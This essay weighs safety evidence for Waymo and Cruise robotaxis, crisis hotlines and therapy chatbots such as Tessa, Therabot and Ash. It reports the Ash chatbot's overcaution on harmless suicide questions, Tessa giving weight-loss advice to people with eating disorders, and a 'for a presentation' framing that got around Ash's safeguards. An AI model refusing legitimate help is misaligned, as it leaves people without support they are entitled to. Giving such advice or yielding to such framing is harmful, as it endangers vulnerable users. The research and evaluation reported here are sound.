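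The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published a comparison in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction for all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. That is plausible, because people report injury crashes more reliably, and the same study found that Waymo's cars were in about 76% fewer of those there.

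Critics have several objections to these comparisons:

- **Low standard.** Streetsblog USA calls the human benchmark "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than the average driver's does not by itself make a car safe. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown.
- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample of crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and those crashes fell by 82% too.
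- **Easier conditions.** The cars keep to mapped city roads, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- **Voluntary mileage.** No national rule makes companies publish the miles they drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can therefore cover only the companies that choose to, and a company with a bad record has little reason to.
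- **Harm outside crashes.** In Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion until a deputy constable drove it away, as DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, reported. A delay like this does not appear in any crash rate.

None of these objections comes close to cancelling an 80% reduction in injuries, at least where Waymo operates. But the evidence on fault means Waymo would fail a zero-tolerance standard. According to Boing Boing (2025), reporters in Arizona collected police reports on 71 crashes involving Waymo cars and found that officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of them.

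### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. The law firm Reyes Law lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026, with no finding that a Waymo caused any of them. In the first, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025, a fast-moving car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died. Highways News' *San Francisco* calls the Waymo "entirely blameless". In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

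Suppose Waymo's cars have caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the American average for all road deaths. The comparison also favours Waymo, because the average includes deaths for which no driver was to blame.

A fairer comparison counts every fatal crash that either human drivers or Waymo's cars are involved in. Human drivers in the institute's study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. They were in three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record is encouraging but does not prove that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes, although their advantage in serious injuries is beyond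 reasonable doubt.

### Cruise and the cost of concealment

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival, lost its permit after a single injury. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first accounts to regulators left out the dragging.

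California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Because California gave both reasons, nobody can tell whether it would have suspended the permits for the injury alone. According to headlines in an NBC Bay Area series, Cruise later had to pay $112,500 for withholding information from state regulators and then gave up robotaxis.

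Waymo's treatment suggests that it might not have. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road in Santa Monica. The car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and the child had minor injuries. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that Waymo notified the federal regulator the same day. Federal agencies opened investigations, and Waymo kept operating. The Santa Monica injury was also much less serious, so candour was not the only difference between the two cases.

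Under either standard, regulators have good reason to punish concealment harshly. A net-benefit judgement depends on counting harms correctly, and a company that hides one serious injury may have hidden others. Cruise might have argued that its cars were safer overall than human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

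### From miles to conversations

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers depends on a measure of use, a record of crashes, and a clear alternative, none of which has an agreed equivalent for chatbots.

Comparing crashes with miles driven shows whether a rise in crashes reflects more danger or just more driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported incidents with automated cars rose between 2020 and 2024, while the rate of incidents per mile in California fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but the growth in driving could explain the growth in incidents. Neither Altman's remark about deaths linked to Autopilot nor the post about ChatGPT that Musk had shared included a measure of how much the product was used.

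A chatbot's rate of harm could be measured per message, conversation, hour or user, and the choice affects the result. Suppose ten users die because of a chatbot in a year, and the company then redesigns it so that everyone talks to it twice as often. If another ten die the next year, the rate per conversation has halved but the rate per user has not changed. Harm may also build up over months, in which case no single conversation corresponds to the mile in which a car crashed.

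Extra use causes a similar but smaller problem for cars. By Waymo's figures, each million miles that replace human driving prevent about 3.1 injury crashes, while each million miles that would not otherwise have been driven add about 0.7. Total injury crashes would rise only if the added miles outnumbered the replaced ones by more than four to one.

Crashes are also much easier to record than chatbot harms. A driverless car's sensors detect the impact, federal rules require the company to report any crash with an alleged injury, and police often write their own report. The federal reports are heavily redacted, but outsiders can still count the crashes. A chatbot user may die by suicide days after the last conversation, and the company may never hear of it.

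A chatbot's replies in tests are easier to count, and the rule of three applies to them directly. If testers run 10,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis and find no prohibited reply, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 prohibited replies in a million real conversations, even if the simulated users behaved just like real ones. A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that a widely used chatbot will never give a prohibited reply.

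The biggest difference between driverless cars and chatbots is what people would use instead. Someone who does not take a robotaxi usually travels the same streets with a human driver, and Waymo can adjust its comparison for the district. Someone who does not talk to a chatbot about suicide might talk to a therapist or a friend, search the web, or tell nobody. A chatbot's reply could be worse than a good therapist's but better than none. Averaging over these alternatives would require knowing how often users would turn to each one, which nobody records.

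Applying Britain's standard for driverless cars to chatbots would mean requiring a chatbot to respond at least as well as a careful and competent human helper. That would be a reasonable goal, and it would avoid excusing bad replies on the ground that many people have no help at all. But making it a condition for allowing the chatbot could remove the only help some users have.

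## Crisis hotlines and the callers they fail

A crisis hotline is probably the closest older equivalent to a chatbot for someone thinking about suicide. It offers a conversation with a stranger at almost any hour, usually free and often anonymous. Some callers die, and in 2022 British coroners published two reports that raised concerns about National Health Service crisis lines, according to Future Care Capital. One man had told his local line that he was suicidal and scared. A worker told Future Care Capital that nurses were often too busy to take urgent calls and that staff could not always call back within the intended 15 minutes.

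Governments have kept funding hotlines despite such failures. In July 2022 the United States replaced its national line's ten-digit number with 988, as part of an expansion costing more than $1.5 billion. Calls, texts and chats rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024 (*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*). KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the volume was 15% higher than a year earlier.

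Researchers judge crisis hotlines by whether counsellors follow guidelines, whether callers feel better afterwards and, more recently, whether fewer people in the population die, rather than by whether every caller survives. Gould (2025) notes in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* that the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that funds 988, also counts clients' opinions of their care as an official outcome measure.

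### What researchers heard on the calls

In 2003 and 2004 Brian Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. Their paper, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), concludes that the centres may have saved some lives but that "occasionally unacceptable responses occur".

Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) report in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* that counsellors never asked 723 of 1,431 callers, about half, about suicide. In 159 calls the counsellor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had a specific plan, but the counsellor asked whether an attempt was already under way in only 30 of them. Mishara's team judged that these assessments broke both the profession's accreditation guidelines and the centres' own procedures.

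The monitors also heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of these cases, and in eight the caller changed their mind. Counsellors did nothing to start a rescue in ten.

Many callers still seemed better by the end of their calls. The Lifeline Research Foundation's *Summary of Research and Evaluation of Crisis Helplines* (2013) reports that about 52% were less confused and 40% more hopeful, although roughly one in ten became more apprehensive, sad, hopeless or confused. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* describes a later study of 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines in which, similarly, nearly half the callers were less distressed by the end. The centres varied greatly in how often they asked about suicide.

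Joiner and colleagues point out that therapists and family doctors also often fail to ask. A chatbot expected only to match a typical human helper would therefore be held to a lower standard than the guidelines set, though this doesn't excuse the hotlines.

### What happened to callers afterwards

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould et al., 2007) covers 1,085 suicidal callers whom eight centres assessed with standard questions near the start and end of each call. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell significantly during the calls. The researchers reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. Their pain and hopelessness had fallen further, but their intent to die had not. Of those 380, 43% still had suicidal thoughts in the weeks after the call, and 3% (about 11 people) attempted suicide.

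When the researchers asked what had helped, 44 of the 380 said the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. These accounts have the same weakness as those of users who credit ChatGPT with their survival. The follow-up also missed 65% of the original callers, including anyone who had died. And people tend to call at their worst moments, so many would have felt better weeks later without any help.

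A companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), followed callers whom the centres had classed as in crisis but not suicidal. Of the 801 people the researchers reached, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those said they had told the counsellor.

None of these studies randomly assigned some callers to get no conversation, which would have meant leaving suicidal people without an answer. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that measured outcomes some time after the contact. Most followed a single group of callers with no comparison group, and only one was a randomised trial. A more recent review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found nine studies of telephone lifelines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. Their agreement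 adds little evidence if most of them also lacked a comparison group.

The Lifeline Research Foundation describes a 1997 review of 14 studies that compared suicide rates in places with and without crisis centres. The studies' results ranged from no association to slightly lower rates where centres existed.

### The 988 mortality study

Much stronger claims followed an April 2026 JAMA study in which Vishal Patel, Michael Liu and Anupam Jena estimated how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if 988 had never launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) gives the details.

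The researchers fitted a seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average model to deaths from 1999 until the launch, then used it to forecast deaths through December 2024. The model predicts each figure from recent figures, recent forecast errors, the time of year and the long-term trend. Lu and colleagues had used a similar approach to study the antidepressant warnings.

The model predicted 39,901 deaths between July 2022 and December 2024, but 35,529 occurred, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer. The researchers then compared the ten states where answered calls had grown most with the ten where they had grown least.

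| Group | Growth in monthly calls | Suicide deaths below projection (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | More than doubled | 11.0% (8.7% to 13.1%) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten high-uptake states | 146.2% | 18.2% (15.2% to 21.1%) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten low-uptake states | 23.6% | 10.6% (7.9% to 13.2%) |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | Less likely to use 988 | 4.5% (1.8% to 7.1%) |

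Cancer deaths, which a hotline should not affect, did not change significantly. England had no comparable launch and no similar fall in suicides among young people. The result also held when the researchers excluded the pandemic years from the baseline.

Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect had looked slight across all ages, and that the fall at ages 15 to 34 appeared only when the team broke the figures down by age (Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026)). Searching through subgroups can turn up flukes, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, and young people use 988 more than others do. The suicide rate in this age group also fell from nearly 18 per 100,000 in 2022 to about 15, after rising from about 11 in 2010, so the result doesn't come only from extending a rising trend.

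It is much harder to show that 988 caused the fall in young adult suicide rates. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, objected that uptake varies between states "in ways that are unlikely to be random". States that promoted 988 heavily may also have spent more on other suicide prevention, she told Scientific American (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*). Call volumes are also hard to compare across states, according to *Interpreting Between-State Variation in 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Call Volume Rates*.

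The state figures themselves suggest that something else was happening. Calls in the low-uptake states grew by less than a quarter, yet deaths there were still 10.6% below projection. A straight line through the two groups of states would put the fall at about 9% in a state where calls had not grown at all. The remaining 30 states fit the hotline explanation even less well. The ten high-uptake states hold about a sixth of the US population, so for the whole country to average 11%, deaths in the middle 30 must have been only about 9% below projection. That is a smaller fall than in the states with the least uptake. (The researchers modelled the groups separately, so the figures may not add up exactly.)

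Chatbots might explain part of the decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the 988 launch. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. The study would have overestimated 988's effect if chatbots prevented suicides in those years, and underestimated it if they caused suicides. But young people in England could also use ChatGPT, and suicides among them did not fall in the same way. Chatbots are therefore unlikely to explain most of the American decline, unless young Americans used them very differently. The English comparison cannot rule out causes specific to the United States, such as an expansion of other mental health services.

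Fortune (2026) reports that Patel and his co-authors acknowledge they cannot say 988 was the only cause. US suicides across all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). The study is reasonable evidence that 988 prevented some deaths but poor evidence that it prevented all 4,372. It also cannot show whether bad calls caused any deaths, because it measures only the net effect.

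### Sending help without consent

Hotlines can also do harm by sending police or an ambulance to someone who has refused them. American centres must do this as a last resort, partly because Mishara's team heard calls in which counsellors sent no help to people who were attempting suicide. Under the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), counsellors must first seek the caller's cooperation. If the caller remains at imminent risk and cannot or will not act to stay safe, counsellors must send help even without consent.

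Practice seems to have changed. Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls from 2012 in which counsellors judged the risk imminent (*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016)). When an attempt was in progress, emergency services went out in about 77% of cases, compared with 18% in Mishara's study. In about a quarter of all 491 calls, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement.

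Such rescues are rare among calls as a whole. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the organisation that runs 988, analysed 1,968,317 calls to centres that reported their data between late 2019 and 2023. Counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls. These dispatches included 16,402 involuntary rescues, or 0.8% of all calls (one in 120). The true share could be as high as 1.1%, because the records don't show whether the caller had agreed to some of the dispatches in which responders never found the person. If the lower rate applied to all phone calls to 988 in 2024, they would have led to roughly 37,000 involuntary rescues.

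A caller's chance of an unwanted visit may depend on which centre answers. In 2007 data from four centres, the share of calls that led to any dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. KFF Health News reports that some centres, but not all, let counsellors tell callers that police are on the way.

Many more people fear a forced rescue than experience one. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. The poll does not show how many suicidal people stayed away because of these fears. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), which draws partly on a survey, argues that people seeking help want the police kept out of mental health crises. The survey's respondents are unlikely to represent all callers, but a national average could hide serious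 harm to a group with particular reason to fear the police.

Samaritans, the largest British helpline, gives more weight to the caller's choice. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* describes its volunteers' role as listening without judging or directing. They generally ask for consent before calling an ambulance, with exceptions such as children and callers who can no longer decide for themselves. This policy may let some people die whom an American counsellor would have tried to rescue, but may also attract callers who would never contact a service that might send the police. The outcome studies don't show which policy saves more lives.

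A chatbot may appeal to people because it cannot send anyone to their home. If its company began alerting the police, some of those users might stop mentioning suicide, and the company would not know how many.

### Training and legal protection

The 2007 studies led the American network to set common standards. Counsellors had to assess a caller's desire to die, capability for suicide, intent, and reasons for living or other protection against suicide. Centres began adopting the standards in January 2007, and the network expected all of them to comply by September. The later policy on imminent risk required centres to have a supervisor on call at all hours and a way to trace callers. It also required counsellors to confirm, where possible, that emergency services had reached the person. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) requires counsellors to check immediately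 for an attempt in progress if a caller says they have done something to harm themselves that day.

Training is less uniform. The organisation that runs 988 offers online courses, but these supplement whatever each local centre provides. In a small survey by CrisisCrowd, some counsellors described regular coaching, while others said they could go months without further training or struggled to get help during a difficult call. Some said managers routinely asked them to limit certain conversations to 15 minutes.

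The law gives hotline workers limited protection from liability. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers at nonprofit organisations from many claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not cover gross negligence or protect the organisation itself. The network's 2010 policy states that it is not a legal standard of care, which depends on the facts of each case. A bereaved family therefore has to show more than a caller's death or a counsellor's departure from the policy.

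### Which reasons carry over to chatbots

Crisis hotlines, including 988 in the United States, have never had randomised evidence that they save lives. If such evidence were required, 988 would have to close, so it would be inconsistent to keep it open but ban a chatbot solely for lacking the same evidence. Hotlines also show that a service can be worth keeping even when it handles many conversations badly, as long as callers would otherwise have had less help.

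But the failures Mishara's team counted were mostly omissions. A counsellor who never asks about suicide may leave the caller no worse off. Some lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged suicide, which would be a different kind of failure, and hotlines' omissions would be a weak excuse for it. A hotline call is also usually a single short contact, while a chatbot can influence someone over months.

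If a chatbot replaces a hotline, as happened when the US National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline in 2023, it has to do better than the counsellors, not just better than no help at all. A chatbot that only refers users to a hotline, as many did when Hepburn tested them in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, still depends on those counsellors and may send frightened users to the service they were avoiding.

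Chatbots have one clear advantage in quality control. A company can change how its chatbot responds in every conversation at once, whereas the hotline network had to retrain staff at more than 100 independent centres. A harmful change would spread just as quickly, so the advantage depends on someone noticing the mistake.

Hotlines let outsiders look for such mistakes. Mishara's team listened to calls as they happened and published results that embarrassed the centres, and the network then tightened its rules. Chatbot companies could similarly give independent researchers a random sample of conversations that mention suicide. Altman's objection about privacy is serious, but the hotline researchers learned how often counsellors failed without publishing the callers' conversations.

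## Therapy chatbots tested in trials: Tessa, Therabot and Ash

Researchers have tested several therapy chatbots in randomised trials, but have almost never tested crisis hotlines this way. One was Tessa, a chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders in women. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it. Tessa was rule-based, so it could only send replies the team had written in advance. It led women through eight short conversations on subjects such as body image, exercise and the media, using ideas from cognitive behavioural therapy.

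The team randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to use Tessa or to join a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that after six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations more among Tessa's users. This is a small effect, which would leave the average user less concerned than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. A broader measure of eating-disorder symptoms improved more with Tessa at three months but not at six, and depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups at either point. The most valuable result was that the odds of still being free of an eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high with Tessa (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

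Tessa made mistakes even though its replies were scripted. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies. Tessa sometimes gave praise written for cheerful answers to women who had just said they hated themselves. The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording, and found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments it read after early March 2020. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours over six months.

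### The version that gave weight-loss advice

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had funded Tessa, put it on its website in February 2022. In March 2023 NEDA told staff and volunteers that it would close its helpline and use Tessa more. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* The helpline could not respond at once to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer to a message. Four days after their vote to unionise was certified, the staff learned that they would lose their jobs, though NEDA denied any connection.

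In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa and received weight-loss advice. She had told the chatbot about her eating disorder, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, and a psychologist who tested it got similar advice. Dieting advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder even when it would be harmless to most people. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

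By then Tessa was no longer the product the researchers had tested. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which composes new replies instead of choosing from a script. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* reports that the change came after Tessa had gone live on NEDA's website. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused (WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023)).

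The helpline's users also differed from the trial's participants. The researchers had designed Tessa for women at risk of an eating disorder, and their screening excluded those who already seemed to have one. Many people who contacted the helpline were already seriously ill, so the trial would have been weak evidence for offering them even the original Tessa.

### Whether NEDA was right to withdraw Tessa

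Thompson justified the withdrawal with something close to a zero-tolerance rule about behaviour. In an email to HuffPost, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, she said that NEDA did not accept harmful messages even 0.1% of the time. Tessa sent about 44 messages per user in Chan's study, so at that rate about 4% of users would receive at least one harmful message if these were spread evenly. In practice, the harmful messages probably clustered in fewer conversations.

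Under a rule that strict, NEDA acted too late. In October 2022, it had received screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating-disorder charity to avoid "unhealthy" foods. The wording soon disappeared, but Tessa stayed online. Rauws said the advice came from the script, not from generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

The net-benefit standard also supports withdrawing the chatbot, at least temporarily. All the good evidence was about the rule-based version, and nobody had shown that the altered one helped anyone. Restoring the old version would have been best if NEDA could have been sure of getting it. But TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that Thompson quoted Rauws as saying Cass was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had produced such content. A few weeks without a prevention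 course would have done users little harm.

Keeping the original Tessa offline permanently would be harder to defend. Women who might have used it would go without it, like the trial's waiting-list group, in which more women developed eating disorders than in the group given Tessa. Closing the helpline was probably a larger loss. By Thompson's count, just over 2,500 people had ever used Tessa, a small fraction of the number who contacted the helpline in a single year.

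### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, a co-author of the study of Tessa's transcripts, also led the development of Therabot, which uses generative AI throughout. His team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models' replies were unsafe or ineffective. The team then wrote its own training conversations with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. In tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice, which gave the team the confidence to start a trial.

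Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the results of the Therabot trial in March 2025. They had recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The participants had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

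Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. These figures compare users with themselves at the start of the trial, so they overstate the chatbot's effect, because some users would have felt better anyway. Comparing users with people on the waiting list helps correct for this, and the users did improve more.

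A waiting list is still an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are missing out and get neither attention nor a daily reminder to think about their mood. Jacobson said the improvements were comparable to those from good outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial was assigned to a human therapist. But a waiting list is a reasonable comparison for people who would otherwise have no help, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were not receiving medication or other therapy when they joined.

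The researchers also tested Therabot with safeguards that few commercial chatbots have. If it detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Jacobson told a government committee that staff also read every message in near real time and intervened when necessary (FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025)). Heinz said that the team did not often see dangerous disclosures or inappropriate replies, but had to be ready to act at once. The trial therefore measured the effect of a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Therabot could do worse alone, and Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

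Even with that safety net, the trial is far too small to show how the chatbot affects the risk of death. If none of the 106 users died, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/106, or about 2,800 deaths per 100,000 users. At a typical rate of 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 2 per 100,000 would occur in eight weeks. A trial with no deaths would therefore be compatible with a chatbot that made suicide a thousand times more likely or one that prevented every suicide. People with depression have a higher base rate, but it is still far below the trial's upper limit. To show that the yearly rate was no higher than 15 per 100,000, researchers would have to follow 20,000 users for a year without a suicide.

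### What the pooled trials add

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. On average, people who used a chatbot had fewer symptoms than those who did not, by 0.30 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so the evidence only just rules out an average effect of zero.

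The trials' results also varied widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of −0.85 to 1.67. That range runs from serious harm to enormous benefit, partly because the trials had so little in common. One gave patients explanations from ChatGPT before knee surgery, and another used a chatbot in an English-speaking course and measured the students' anxiety. A favourable average from such different trials is weak evidence for any particular therapy chatbot.

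Average symptom scores also cannot show whether a chatbot badly harmed a few people. To find such cases, trials must record adverse events (any harm to a participant during the study) and report them for both groups. The pooled analysis covered symptoms such as depression and anxiety, so it cannot provide the count of serious harms needed to apply either standard.

### The audit of Ash

Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, is already on the market. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran Ash through four published sets of test prompts and then examined 20,000 real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which had a strong interest in a good result. One of them, Thomas Hull, had asked the government committee in November 2025 to treat products like Ash as low-risk and to avoid overly prescriptive new rules.

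On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful. The rate rose to 10% after the testers added that the request was for a presentation, a common way of getting around safeguards. Ash did better than the general-purpose chatbots in the same tests.

In a second set, the researchers asked 30 questions about suicide 100 times each. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, which the paper's abstract counts among the failure rates. But some questions were harmless, such as one about how to help a suicidal friend, which clinicians had rated as low-risk. Ash gave direct answers to only 27% of the low-risk questions. A direct answer to those would usually be better, so the low rate of direct answers partly reflects excessive caution.

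The researchers used a language model to flag any real conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm. They then checked which of these Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught. Two psychologists read the rest, looking for cases where a user was at risk and received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
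| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Of the rest, confirmed by psychologists as involving risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of those, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three missed cases involved self-harm, and none involved suicidal thoughts. The paper gives the failure rate as 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 include more than 260 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. If all 456 conversations caught by the classifier involved risk, the rate among users at risk was 3 in 536, or 0.56%. The rate would be higher if some of those 456 were also false alarms.

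Both figures are lower limits, because no clinician read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If one in 1,000 of those contained a missed case, there would be 19 more. The clean result in December is also weaker evidence because the researchers changed the threshold for review. In September they sent a conversation for review if the judge had flagged it in any of four runs, but in December they required three, so borderline cases like those missed in September might never have reached the psychologists.

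Stamatis and colleagues are probably right to conclude that tests can misjudge how a chatbot performs in real use, but their comparison does not establish it. They tested Ash's language model without the safety classifier, which was running in the real conversations. They also counted different failures, which were harmful or direct replies in the tests and missing crisis resources in real use. And every test prompt was about a dangerous subject, while most real conversations were not. Any one of these differences could make the failure rate look lower in real use.

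Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, called the results reassuring in *Chatbot Safety* but noted that they were a lower bound. He pointed out that human clinicians miss many people too. Roughly half of those who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, and most deny any intent when asked. Stamatis and colleagues write that AI, including their own product, should arguably meet a stricter standard than clinicians, because it has no licensing process or similar outside accountability.

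Insel also doubts the measure, since there is little evidence that showing someone a hotline number helps. In one of the three missed cases, Ash gave no number but talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. Under a behaviour rule that requires crisis resources, this was a failure, though the conversation may well have helped. The audit did not follow anyone up, so it could not show whether any of the 77 users who did get a number later came to harm.

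### Calling users who are at risk

Insel would rather have chatbots connect people at risk with a human. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tried this with a chatbot called Sona in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. They told participants in advance that a member of the clinical team would contact anyone whose answers raised a safety concern.

In the first phase, 624 adults filled in a questionnaire, and 81 reported some thoughts of death or self-harm. A clinician tried to call each of the 81, on average 11 minutes after the alert, but reached 25 (31%). In the second phase, a language model also checked each conversation after it ended. Over 30 days, the system raised alerts about 172 of 650 participants, and clinicians reached 73 (42%). The clinicians had added text messages by then, which may have helped.

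The response was fast and well staffed, but it still failed to reach most of the people it was for. Those people did get crisis resources on screen or by email. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a call made anyone safer. Some participants whom clinicians reached said the approach was helpful, but the researchers invited only seven people to interviews.

The staffing would also be hard to provide on a large scale. Conversations alone triggered 50 alerts among the 650 participants in a month, so a chatbot with a million similar users would trigger about 77,000 a month. A more typical group would trigger fewer, because the researchers had selected people with at least mild symptoms. But a commercial service would need clinicians at weekends too, whereas Sona's worked only on weekdays. The protocol also allowed clinicians to request a welfare check when they could not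 confirm that someone was safe, which could deter users who avoid hotlines for fear of the police.

### The FDA's advisers

The FDA regulates a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. That month it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence it should require.

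The FDA's staff described a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who had refused therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee saw benefits, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. It also wanted a doctor to examine each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse.

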